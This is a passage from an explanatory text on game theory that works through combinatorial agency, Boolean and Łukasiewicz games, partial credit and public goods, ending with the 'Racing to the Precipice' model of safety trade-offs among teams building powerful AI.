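Game theorists also call an outcome function a game form. An electoral system is one, because it turns ballots into a winner by the same rule however much voters like the winner. If a country replaces a single round of voting with run-offs, $g$ changes but nobody's $v_i$ does. If a scandal breaks just before an election, some voters' $v_i$ change but $g$ stays the same. Either change may lead people to vote differently.

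Effort complicates this slightly. An agent who works for a result cares about the result and about the work, so strictly speaking the outcome has to include who worked. It is easier to keep the cost apart and write

$$u_i(a) = v_i(g(a)) - c_i(a_i)$$

where $c_i(a_i)$ is what agent $i$'s own action costs it. The results in this section are only success and failure, and failure is worth 0 to everyone (results in between come in the next section). An outcome function of this kind is a success function. Where chance plays a part, its value $t(a)$ is the probability of success.

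### AND, OR and k-of-n

Suppose a job consists of $n$ subtasks, one for each agent, and let $x_i$ be 1 if agent $i$'s subtask succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under the AND rule, the job succeeds only if every subtask does. An operation needs the surgeon and the anaesthetist, and a brilliant surgeon can't make up for an absent anaesthetist. Under the OR rule, one successful subtask is enough, as when several people search for a lost child. A k-of-n rule requires at least $k$ successes:

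$$f(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ x_1 + \dots + x_n \ge k, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

AND is the case $k = n$, OR is the case $k = 1$, and majority voting lies between them.

Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006), in *Combinatorial Agency*, draw such rules as networks that must carry a message, with each agent controlling one link. Links placed end to end make an AND, since one broken link stops the message, while links placed side by side make an OR. Larger networks combine the two. For example, if several teams work on a problem separately, and a team solves it when all its members succeed, the success function is an OR of ANDs. A majority of three can't be drawn as a network in which each agent has just one link, but it can be written as ($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_2$ and $x_3$) or ($x_1$ and $x_3$).

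### The three-agent job

Babaioff and colleagues designed their model, combinatorial agency, for what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants several agents to make an effort, but sees only whether the job succeeded. In the simplest version, each agent either works, at a cost $c_i$, or shirks for free. Its subtask succeeds with a low probability $\gamma_i$ if it shirks and a higher probability $\delta_i$ if it works, independently of the other subtasks. A Boolean function $f$ (a rule from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no answer, like AND) then determines whether the job succeeds. An agent who gets $p_i$ for success and nothing for failure has the payoff

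$$u_i(a) = p_i\, t(a) - c_i(a_i)$$

In the original model, $p_i$ is a payment that the principal sets according to the agent's marginal contribution. The algebra is the same if the agent is unpaid but values success at $p_i$.

Take three agents who each value success at 10, whether or not they worked for it. Working costs 1. A subtask succeeds with probability 0.2 without effort and 0.9 with it. If two agents work under AND, all three subtasks succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. Under OR, the job fails only if all three subtasks fail, so two workers give it a success probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.992. The full set of success probabilities is:

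| Agents who work | AND | 2-of-3 | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.104 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.328 | 0.936 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.846 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.972 | 0.999 |

An agent deciding whether to work needs the differences between the rows. Its marginal contribution is the rise in the success probability when it works instead of shirking and nobody else changes anything:

$$\Delta_i(a_{-i}) = t(\text{work}, a_{-i}) - t(\text{shirk}, a_{-i})$$

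Working is a best response when $p_i \Delta_i(a_{-i})$ is at least $c_i$. In this job, effort therefore has to raise the success probability by at least 0.1. Multiplying each difference by 10 gives an agent's gain from working, to compare with the cost of 1:

| Others who work | AND | 2-of-3 | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 2.24 | 4.48 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 5.18 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5.67 | 1.26 | 0.07 |

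Under AND, an agent should work if at least one colleague does, and shirk otherwise. Nobody working is therefore an equilibrium, since working alone would add 0.28 to an agent's payoff and subtract 1. Everyone working is also an equilibrium. Anything in between is unstable, because a lone worker would rather stop, and if two agents work, the third would rather join them. So either all three work and each expects a payoff of 6.29, or nobody does and each expects 0.08.

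This has the structure of the stag hunt, but the agents need far less faith in each other. Suppose an agent thinks that each colleague will work with probability $q$, independently. A colleague's subtask then succeeds with probability $0.2 + 0.7q$. The agent's own effort adds 0.7 to the chance that its subtask succeeds, and this helps only if both other subtasks succeed too, so working is better when

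$$0.7\,(0.2 + 0.7q)^2 > 0.1$$

That holds for any $q$ above about 0.25, where the stag hunters needed 0.75.

Babaioff and colleagues let the principal suggest the best equilibrium and assume that the agents follow. They also mention a stricter requirement, that no other equilibrium exists. The AND job would meet this requirement if one agent valued success at 36 instead of 10. That agent would work even alone, because 36 × 0.028 is just over 1. The other two would then each have a colleague at work, so they would work too, and the equilibrium in which nobody works would disappear.

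Under OR, by contrast, an agent gains less from working when a colleague also works. The gain is 4.48 if both colleagues shirk, but only 0.56 if one of them works. There are three pure equilibria (equilibria without randomising), each with a different agent working and the other two shirking. The worker's expected payoff is 8.36 and each shirker's is 9.36, so every agent would rather be one of the two who shirk, but the payoffs don't determine which agent works.

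The agents could also randomise. If each works with probability 0.60, none can gain by deviating alone, and each expects about 8.86. But about 6% of the time nobody works. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2010) proves that an equilibrium in which two or more agents randomise is never strong, because those agents would all gain by agreeing to work for certain. Here such an agreement would give each agent 8.99. It wouldn't last without enforcement, since an agent who broke it would save a cost of 1 and lose only 0.07.

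One worker is also too few for the group. If welfare is the sum of the payoffs, in a unit that counts the same for everyone, it is 27.08 with one worker, 27.76 with two and 26.97 with three. A second worker adds 0.56 to each agent's expected payoff, or 1.68 in all, which is more than the 1 that the effort takes from that worker's payoff. But the second worker gets only 0.56 of the benefit, so working leaves that worker worse off. Economists call it free riding when an agent leaves the effort to others and enjoys the result anyway. The AND job doesn't have this problem once everyone is working, because an agent who stopped would save 1 in effort but lose 5.67.

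### Complements and substitutes

Efforts are complements if an agent's effort contributes more when more of the others work, and substitutes if it contributes less. In her survey *Combinatorial Contract Design*, Feldman (2025) gives the standard mathematical definitions. Let $t(S)$ be the success probability when the agents in the set $S$ work. The success function is supermodular, which makes efforts complements, if

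$$t(T \cup \{j\}) - t(T) \ \ge \ t(S \cup \{j\}) - t(S)$$

whenever $T$ contains everyone in $S$ and agent $j$ is in neither. It is submodular, which makes efforts substitutes, if the inequality runs the other way. In the table of gains, the AND column rises as more colleagues work and the OR column falls.

Both patterns have the same cause, which is that an agent's action matters only where it changes the result. Under AND, an agent's subtask decides the result only if all the other subtasks succeed. Under OR, it decides the result only if all the others fail. When effort raises a subtask's chance of success from $\gamma$ to $\delta$, the agent's marginal contribution is

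$$\Delta_i(a_{-i}) = (\delta - \gamma) \times \Pr(\text{agent } i\text{'s subtask decides the result})$$

With both colleagues working, that probability is 0.81 under AND and 0.01 under OR. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.567 and 0.007, matching the table. The third agent is equally competent in both jobs, but under OR its colleagues have nearly always finished the job already, so its work rarely changes the outcome, much as a single vote rarely changes the result of a large election.

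The 2-of-3 rule fits neither category. An agent's subtask decides the result when exactly one of the other two succeeds, which is most likely when one colleague works and the other shirks. The gain from working is therefore 2.24 when neither colleague works, 5.18 when one does and 1.26 when both do. All three gains exceed the cost, so working is dominant and everyone works. If success were worth only 4 to each agent, the gains would be 0.90, 2.07 and 0.50, and there would be two kinds of pure equilibrium, one in which nobody works and one in which exactly two agents do. To reach the second, the agents would have to trust each other to work, as under AND, and also settle who shirks, as under OR.

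Whether efforts are complements can therefore depend on the probabilities as well as the rule. In the paper on mixed strategies, Babaioff and colleagues prove that AND, applied to all or some of the subtasks, is the only rule that makes efforts complements for every choice of $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_i$. OR always makes them substitutes. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), the journal version of the original paper, treats perfect complementarity and perfect substitution as the two extremes.

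The difference affects how many agents it is best to put on a job. In an example from the original paper, two agents each have a subtask that succeeds with probability 1/4 without effort and 3/4 with it, and effort costs each agent 1. Someone who commands both agents and bears their costs should leave both idle under AND until success is worth 4, and then set both to work. Under OR, the first agent should start once success is worth 8/3 and the second once it is worth 8. With any number of identical agents, it is still best to start them all at once under AND and one by one under OR. The same is true for a principal who can't see effort and has to pay for success, although in the example the second agent under OR is then worth hiring only when success is worth about 103. For majority rule, Babaioff and colleagues have only conjectured, based on simulations, that the principal first hires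 a group and then adds agents one at a time.

This analysis assumes that the success probabilities are known. Babaioff and colleagues ask in a footnote how anyone would find them for a real collaborative project, and don't have an answer. The analysis also makes the strong assumption that the subtasks are independent. Three pumps on the same power cable tend to fail together, so a second or third pump adds less protection than the OR column suggests.

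### Boolean games: a goal for each agent

If effort always succeeds and shirking always fails, the success function is a logical formula about who works, with no probabilities. The agents needn't share one formula, and in a Boolean game each has its own. Harrenstein and colleagues introduced these games in 2001 for two players with opposed interests. *Compact preference representation and Boolean games* (Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues, 2009) defines them for any number of players with any goals.

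The definition consists of a set of players, a set of variables that can be true or false, an assignment of each variable to exactly one player, and a formula $\varphi_i$ for each player $i$. A player's action is a choice of true or false for every variable it controls, so a joint action sets the value of every variable. Player $i$ gets a payoff of 1 if these values make $\varphi_i$ true and 0 otherwise.

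*Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two players. Player 1 controls the variable $p$ and wants $q$ to be true. Player 2 controls $q$ and $r$ and wants at least one of them to be true. Player 1 can't affect whether its goal is met, while player 2 can reach its goal alone by making $q$ true, $r$ true or both. Each of these three choices forms an equilibrium with either value of $p$, so there are six equilibria, and player 1 reaches its goal in four of them. Wooldridge and colleagues describe the case in which player 2 picks $q$ as a happy outcome, but player 2's goal gives it no reason to prefer $q$ to $r$.

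This kind of indifference is common when agents care only about their goals. In a Boolean game version of the three-agent job, each agent's goal is that all three work. Everyone working and nobody working are still equilibria, but there are now three more in which only one agent works. That agent achieves nothing but has no reason to stop. If the goal is instead that at least one agent works, all seven joint actions in which someone works are equilibria.

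Costs remove most of these equilibria. *Cooperative Boolean Games*, by Dunne, van der Hoek and colleagues, introduced costs for setting a variable to true, and Wooldridge and colleagues allow a cost for either value. An agent first tries to satisfy its goal and, among the actions that do equally well on that, prefers the one with the lowest cost. If working has any cost, the job has the same equilibria as in the version with probabilities: two for AND (all work or none do) and three for OR (a different agent works alone in each).

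In the two-player example, suppose that making $q$ true has a cost of 10 for player 2 and everything else is free. Player 2 then makes only $r$ true, and player 1 can do nothing about it. An outside authority could fix this with a tax of 11 on making $r$ true, since $q$ would then be the cheaper way for player 2 to reach its goal. Player 2 could avoid both the cost and the tax by making both variables false, but no tax could induce it to do so, because no saving makes up for missing its goal.

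Sometimes the players can manage without the authority. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) describes two players who each control a light switch. Player $a$ wants $b$'s switch on, and player $b$ wants both on. Player $a$ pays 5 to turn its switch on and 4 to turn it off, while $b$ pays 2 either way. Left alone, $a$ turns its switch off to save 1, so $b$ misses its goal. If $b$ offers beforehand to cover 3 of $a$'s cost, $a$ turns the switch on and both reach their goals. But the arrangement isn't stable, because any offer above 1 would be enough and $b$ would rather offer less.

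### What two-valued goals leave out

Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Principal-Agent Boolean Games*, express the goal-first preference as a payoff function. If $c_i(a)$ is agent $i$'s cost under the joint action $a$, and $c_i^*$ is the highest cost it could ever incur, then

$$u_i(a) = \begin{cases} 1 + c_i^* - c_i(a) & \text{if } a \text{ satisfies } \varphi_i \\ -c_i(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

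An agent's payoff is at least 1 whenever it reaches its goal and at most 0 whenever it doesn't, so it prefers reaching the goal at any cost. This makes goal-first agents much less sensitive to cost than the agents in the three-agent job. If the cost of working rose from 1 to 6, all three working would no longer be an equilibrium of the AND job, because each agent gains only 5.67 from its effort. In the Boolean version, all three working is an equilibrium at any cost.

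Goal-first preferences are harder to represent when outcomes are uncertain. An agent who truly puts its goal first would accept any cost for any increase in the probability of reaching it. In the OR job, all three agents would work, even though the last adds only 0.007 to that probability. Such preferences violate the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and Turrini points out that no ordinary expected utility can represent them. The formula above avoids the problem by placing every success a finite distance above every failure, but the size of this gap also determines which risks the agent will take. In the three-agent job, the highest cost is 1, so the formula makes success worth 2 more than failure at equal cost. A lone worker under OR then gains 2 × 0.448 = 0.896 at a cost of 1, so nobody works. Hyland and colleagues apply the formula only to outcomes that are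 certain, where any positive gap would give the same ranking. For uncertain outcomes, Turrini lets the gap vary from agent to agent, so someone has to choose it.

A single formula allows only two levels of satisfaction, even without chance or costs. Bonzon and colleagues show this with a simplified prisoner's dilemma in which each of $n$ prisoners either covers for the others or denounces them. A prisoner goes free if he denounces the others or if nobody denounces anyone, so his goal is that either he denounces or everyone covers. For three prisoners, three short formulas replace an eight-cell table that lists three payoffs per cell.

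But this version is no longer a dilemma. It has two pure equilibria, one where everyone covers and one where everyone denounces, and all the prisoners reach their goals in both. In the original story, each prisoner prefers being the only one who denounces to everyone covering, and prefers everyone covering to everyone denouncing. That ranking has three levels, but a true-or-false formula can represent only two. Bonzon and colleagues therefore replace the single formula with a CP-net, a compact way to write down a ranking of outcomes in which one preference can depend on another. A ranking is enough to find pure equilibria, but analysing agents who randomise requires numerical payoffs.

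## Partial success: payoffs between failure and full success

Under the AND rule, the three-agent job has a payoff of zero if two subtasks succeed and the third fails. Many real jobs aren't all-or-nothing. Suppose three engineers each lay a water pipe to a different village. If only two pipes hold, two villages still have water, and most people would say the project partly succeeded.

They could mean four things by this. They may mean that the project has reached two thirds of its goal, and that this much is useful by itself. Before anyone turns on the water, they may mean only that full success has a probability below one. If each engineer cares about her own village alone, they may mean that two engineers got what they wanted and the third didn't. And if the third engineer is glad that her neighbours have water, they may mean that their success is worth something to her.

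These meanings belong in different parts of a payoff function. The outcome function determines what share of the goal a joint action reaches, and each agent's valuation determines what that share is worth to her. A chance of full success belongs in the success function $t(a)$, and concern for the neighbours belongs in the third engineer's valuation. But if each engineer cares only about her own village, and two succeed while one fails, then two get 1, one gets 0, and nobody has a partial payoff. Calling the project 67% successful averages their payoffs, which requires the common unit that Harsanyi identified.

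### A 60% share and a 60% chance

People often treat "60% done" and "60% likely to succeed" as the same number. Let $v(x)$ be an agent's utility for reaching a share $x$ of the goal, with $v(0) = 0$ and $v(1) = 1$. A 60% chance of full success, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of

$$0.6\,v(1) + 0.4\,v(0) = 0.6$$

If failure has utility 0 and full success has utility 1, a 60% chance of full success, with failure otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6. A guaranteed 60% share of success has utility $v(0.6)$, so the two options are equally good only if $v(0.6) = 0.6$. The corresponding options are equally good at every percentage exactly when utility is linear in the share, $v(x) = x$.

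If the first litres of water matter most, utility might be $\sqrt{x}$. The certain share is then worth about 0.77, so the agent prefers it to the gamble. If most of the value comes at the end, utility might be $x^2$, and the share is worth only 0.36. For someone who wants to cross a river, 60% of a bridge is worth nothing. None of these agents is making a mistake, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory defines the utility of a partial result as the chance of full success that the agent would accept in exchange for it, just as a trip to Bangkok had a utility of 3/4.

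Linear utility has a practical advantage when subtasks can fail together, because an agent can calculate its expected utility without knowing how the failures are related. Suppose each of three subtasks succeeds with probability 0.6. If they are independent, all three succeed with probability 0.216 and at least one does with probability 0.936. If they succeed or fail together because they depend on the same power cable, both probabilities are 0.6. An agent that needs all three subtasks, or at least one, therefore has to know how the failures are related. The expected share of finished subtasks is 0.6 in both cases, so expected linear utility is the same.

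### Goals that can be partly true

A Boolean goal can't represent these shares, because it is either true or false. *Łukasiewicz Games* (Marchioni and Wooldridge, 2015) still writes an agent's goal as a logical formula, but uses Łukasiewicz logics, in which a formula's truth value can lie between 0 and 1.

A Łukasiewicz game has the same parts as a Boolean game, including a formula $\varphi_i$ for each player $i$. But a player's action gives each variable the player controls a value, either anywhere from 0 to 1 or on a fixed grid $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. Player $i$'s payoff is the value of $\varphi_i$. With $k = 1$, the only values are 0 and 1, so the game is an ordinary Boolean game. The main ways to combine two values $x$ and $y$ are as follows.

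| Formula | Value | With $x = 0.6$, $y = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| not $p$ | $1 - x$ | 0.4 |
| $p \wedge q$ | $\min(x, y)$ | 0.6 |
| $p \odot q$ | $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ | 0.3 |
| $p \vee q$ | $\max(x, y)$ | 0.7 |
| $p \oplus q$ | $\min(1, x + y)$ | 1 |
| $p \ominus q$ | $\max(0, x - y)$ | 0 |

If $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, then $\wedge$ and $\odot$ both reduce to "and", while $\vee$ and $\oplus$ both reduce to "or". For values in between, the two operations in each pair can differ, so whoever writes the goal has to decide which one fits. Truth values here measure how much of something has been achieved, not how likely it is. If $x$ is 0.6 and $y$ is 0.7, none of the four operations gives 0.42, the probability that two independent events with those probabilities both happen.

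The rules of the three-agent job also apply when subtasks are only partly finished. If the subtasks are finished to the degrees 1, 1 and 0.5, the AND formula $p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge p_3$ gives 0.5 and the OR formula gives 1. The 2-of-3 formula gives the middle value, which is 1. Some versions of the logic also allow division by whole numbers. Adding a third of each variable then gives the average degree of completion, about 0.83.

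Graded values also restore the prisoner's dilemma that Bonzon and colleagues lost when they wrote it with true-or-false goals. Marchioni and Wooldridge let each of two prisoners confess to a degree $x_i$, from 0 for silence to 1 for handing over all the evidence. Prisoner 1's payoff is

$$f_1(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Each prisoner gets 2/3 if both stay silent and 1/3 if both confess fully. If one confesses fully and the other stays silent, they get 1 and 0 respectively. Prisoners can also confess partially, but each extra unit of confession adds 1/3 to a prisoner's own payoff whatever the other does, so full confession is dominant.

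In a second example, intermediate levels matter a great deal. Two players choose how much effort to make, and the lower effort determines most of the result:

$$u_i(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\min(x_1, x_2) - \tfrac{1}{4}\big(x_i - \min(x_1, x_2)\big)$$

Economists call this a weak-link game. If both players choose 0.5, a player who does more loses a quarter of a unit of payoff for each extra unit of effort, and a player who does less loses a third of a unit for each unit of effort withheld, so neither gains by changing. The same argument works at every common level, so the game has infinitely many equilibria, with payoffs from 2/3 to 1. The AND job had only two pure equilibria, so allowing intermediate levels of effort has added many equilibria that fall short of the best result.

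When values can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and division is allowed, the formulas represent exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces with rational coefficients, so they can't represent a product such as $x_1 x_2$. For finite games, the original definition instead requires actions and payoffs to take their values from the same set. Běhounek, Cintula and colleagues (2018), in *Representing Strategic Games and Their Equilibria in Many-Valued Logics*, illustrate this restriction with three firms that each decide whether to adopt a new technology.

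The market has a fixed size, so the firms can only win customers from one another. A firm that adopts alone gains $c$, and the others lose $c/2$ each. If two adopt, they gain $c/2$ each and the third loses $c$. If all or none adopt, nothing changes. There are two actions but five possible payoffs, from $-c$ to $c$. Běhounek and colleagues therefore let firms choose only 0 (stay put) or 1 (adopt), while payoffs can be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Firm 1's formula is

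$$\varphi_1 = \Big(\tfrac12 \oplus \big(\tfrac12 \wedge v_1\big)\Big) \ominus \Big(\big(\tfrac14 \wedge v_2\big) \oplus \big(\tfrac14 \wedge v_3\big)\Big)$$

Suppose firms 1 and 2 adopt and firm 3 doesn't. The left bracket is then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the right bracket is 1/4 + 0 = 1/4, so the formula gives firm 1 3/4. The rule $2c(x - 1/2)$ converts this to the original payoff, $c/2$. If all three adopt, the left bracket is still 1 but the right bracket is 1/2, so the formula gives firm 1 1/2, which converts to a payoff of 0. Adopting always raises the formula's value for a firm by 1/2, so all three adopt and each gets a payoff of 0.

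Běhounek and colleagues prove that every finite game with rational payoffs has such a representation, with the same equilibria, including randomised ones. The randomised equilibria stay the same because the conversion changes only the zero and the unit of the payoffs. If some payoffs are irrational, their most general construction preserves only the order of the payoffs, and so only the equilibria without randomising. The formula in the general proof has one clause for every joint action, which makes it about as long as the payoff table. The technology formula is short because that game has a simple structure.

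### When the goal comes first and the quantity second

A Łukasiewicz payoff measures success and savings on a single scale. Two thirds of a job can be worth 2/3, and an agent will trade a little success for a large enough saving. An agent that treats its goal as non-negotiable needs a different kind of payoff. *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues, 2020) uses a pair, a yes-or-no goal and a number. As in Boolean games with costs, the goal comes first and the number only breaks ties. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries order words.

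Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that has to deliver packages and, as long as it delivers them, should use little fuel. They study processes that run forever and measure fuel use as a long-run average, so a robot that wastes fuel for a million steps and is then efficient forever has the same average as one that was efficient from the start.

For comparison, suppose that effort in the three-agent job always succeeds and shirking always fails. Each finished subtask is worth 0.67 to every agent, and working costs 1. Agents who maximize total value minus cost all shirk, because each one's work earns them only 0.67. Now suppose that the agents care first about finishing the whole job and use value minus cost only to break ties. The equilibria are then the same as in the Boolean version of the job with costs, where either all three work or nobody does. Partial credit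 affects these agents' choices only when their effort doesn't change whether the whole job gets finished.

This kind of payoff conflicts with the continuity condition when results are uncertain, as goal-first preferences do in Boolean games. Gutierrez and colleagues avoid the conflict by considering only processes without chance and agents who don't randomise.

### The three-agent job with partial credit

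The original three-agent job has uncertain subtasks, so a single scale suits it better. Suppose each finished subtask now counts as one third of full success and everything else stays the same. A subtask succeeds with probability 0.9 if its agent works and 0.2 if the agent shirks, and working costs 1. If utility is linear in the share of full success achieved, an agent's expected payoff is the expected share times the agent's value for full success, minus the cost if the agent works.

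Under AND, an agent's subtask mattered only if the other two succeeded. With partial credit, it always decides exactly one third of the result. Working therefore adds

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.2}{3} \approx 0.233$$

of full success, whatever the others do. The table compares what an agent gains from working under the two rules, for agents who value full success at 10 and at 4. Working pays where the gain is above 1.

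| Others who work | AND, value 10 | Thirds, value 10 | AND, value 4 | Thirds, value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.33 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 5.67 | 2.33 | 2.27 | 0.93 |

At a value of 10, partial credit makes working dominant, so the AND job's equilibrium in which nobody works disappears. All three agents work, and each expects 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8. They don't need to trust one another or know what the others are doing.

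At a value of 4, partial credit does the opposite. Working returns 0.93 and costs 1, so shirking is dominant and each agent expects 0.8, though each would expect 2.6 if they all worked. Under AND, all three working is still an equilibrium at this value, since an agent who stopped would lose 2.27 and save only 1. Partial credit lowers the stakes for the last agent, whose failure now loses a third of the job instead of all of it.

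Partial credit can therefore produce cooperation or prevent it, depending on how much the agents value success. Above a value of about 4.3, it makes everyone work. Between about 1.8 and 4.3, it removes an equilibrium in which everyone works, which makes it especially risky for an employer who needs the whole job done. At a value of 4, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.729 if the agents coordinate on working under AND, but with probability 0.008 if credit in thirds leads them all to shirk.

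Credit for every subtask can also lead too many agents to work. Suppose the agents' payoffs follow the OR rule, where one finished subtask is enough, but a manager gets them to act as if each finished subtask earned a third of the value. At a value of 10, all three work. Their OR payoffs then sum to 26.97, slightly less than the 27.08 they would total if one worked and two stayed idle.

A mixed score, with half of the value depending on the share of finished subtasks and half on finishing all three, avoids some of this. At a value of 10, a lone worker gains 0.5 × 2.33 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 1.31, which is enough to make working dominant. At a value of 4, an agent whose colleagues both work gains 1.60 by working, so everyone working is an equilibrium again, though so is nobody working. Uneven mixes also work. At a value of 10, working is dominant as long as at least about 35% of the weight is on the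 share of finished subtasks. At a value of 4, putting just over 5% of the weight on finishing all three makes everyone working an equilibrium again.

### Linear and threshold public goods

The job with thirds is a version of the linear public goods game, one of the standard models of cooperation in economics. A public good is something that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they paid for it. Each of $n$ players has an endowment $w$ and contributes some part $c_i$ of it to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor $r$ and split equally, so player $i$ gets

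$$u_i = w - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j} c_j$$

A contributed unit returns $r/n$ to the player who gave it and $r$ to the group as a whole. If $r$ is between 1 and $n$, each player does best by contributing nothing, but the sum of payoffs is highest when everyone contributes everything. With three players, endowments of 10 and $r = 1.5$, everyone ends up with 10 if nobody contributes and 15 if all contribute everything. If one player contributes nothing and the other two contribute everything, the first gets 20 and the others get 10 each.

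In the three-agent job with thirds, the contribution is one unit of effort. At a value of 4, that unit returns 0.93 to the worker and 2.8 to the group, which gives the usual dilemma. At a value of 10, it returns 2.33 to the worker, and the dilemma disappears because the factor $r$ is 7, larger than the number of players. Marchioni and Wooldridge's graded prisoner's dilemma is also a linear public goods game, with silence as the contribution. Apart from a constant, its payoffs are those of a two-player game with $r = 4/3$.

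A threshold public good provides a fixed benefit $B$ to everyone if contributions reach a target $T$, and nothing otherwise:

$$u_i = \begin{cases} w - c_i + B & \text{if } \sum_j c_j \ge T \\ w - c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the three players have endowments of 10, the target is 12 and the benefit is 10. Nobody can reach the target alone, so everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 10. If each contributes 4, each gets 16. This is also an equilibrium, because a player who gave less would save at most 4 and lose 10, and a player who gave more would waste the extra. Any other contributions that add up to exactly 12 are an equilibrium for the same reason. For example, if two players give 6 and the third gives nothing, the contributors get 14 and the third gets 20.

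Partial effort has different consequences in the two games. In the linear game, each unit contributed does the same good, and each player can tell that giving isn't worth it, whatever the others do. In the threshold game, a total of 11 does no more good than a total of 0, and contributions of 4, 4 and 3 leave the players with only 6, 6 and 7. Even if every player is willing to contribute, they have to agree on how much each gives and trust one another to give it. Returning the contributions when the target is missed removes most of the risk, but there is still an equilibrium in which nobody gives, since a lone contributor achieves nothing. Researchers have tested language models on both kinds of game, and a later section describes the results.

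### When another agent's success matters

In all of these games, each agent cares about the common result and its own costs. Agents can also care about each other's payoffs, as the two cars did once each car's payoff included half of the other's. *Games for the Strategic Influence of Expectations* (Godo and Marchioni, 2014) starts from a Łukasiewicz game and gives each player a second formula, which describes a goal about everyone's expected payoffs. In one example, a bank trades both to earn a profit and to reduce its competitors' expected profits.

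Such goals can remove all equilibria, even if the players randomise. Suppose each of two players chooses a number on a grid from 0 to 1, and the number is that player's basic payoff. Player 1 wants their expected payoffs to be equal, while player 2 wants them to be as far apart as possible. Whatever player 1's expected payoff is, player 2 can create a gap of at least a half by moving to 0 or 1, and player 1 can then close it, so one of them always has a reason to change strategy. In an ordinary game, player 2 could randomise to become unpredictable, but here player 1 only needs to match player 2's average. Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium in randomised strategies doesn't apply, because a player's final payoff is no longer an average over joint actions.

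A simpler way to include another agent's success is to use a single number for how good or bad that success is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) does this in a model of $n$ teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

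A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. Teams don't care who succeeds when $e = 0$, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$. For values in between, a rival's success is a partial success for the losing teams.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level $s$. Each then wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Taking the win from a rival raises its expected payoff from $s(1-e)$ to $s$, a gain of $se$. But it might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

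$$\frac{\varepsilon\, s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

With two teams and $\mu = 1$, maximal enmity leads to a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams choose full safety, so no races end in disaster. With five teams, the probability of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1, 60% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.25. Only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters, so halving enmity has the same effect on safety as halving the number of teams.

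The race is a dilemma for the teams too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) writes a team's expected payoff as

$$\frac{1}{n}\,E[s] + \frac{n-1}{n}(1-e)\,E[s]$$

where $E[s]$ is the expected safety of the winner. For two teams with an enmity of 1, this is half the safety level. In equilibrium each team expects 0.25, while each would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions.

Information makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and $\mu = 1$, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

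| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.50 | 0 |
| Its own capability | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Every team's capability | 0.67 | 0.42 |

If a team knows only its own capability $x$, its equilibrium safety is $x/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the largest risks, because they need the speed most. If everyone's capability is public, a leader that is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$ can choose a safety level of up to $\Delta/e$ before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The risk is therefore greater when the lead is narrow or the enmity $e$ between teams is high.

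*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a pattern that fits the behaviour of weak teams, but the result came from exploratory analysis. The experiment also does not test the effect of enmity, because its risk fell only on whoever took it, whereas a disaster in the race model hurts everyone.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to reduce enmity. Enmity in the payoff function doesn't require hostility. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and gives the loser of a safe race $1 - W$, where $W$ is the size of the winner's advantage, so $W$ plays the same role as enmity, $e$. Two friendly countries could still have a high $W$ if the winner keeps most of the benefits. In that case, an agreement to share the benefits would probably improve safety more than better relations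 would.

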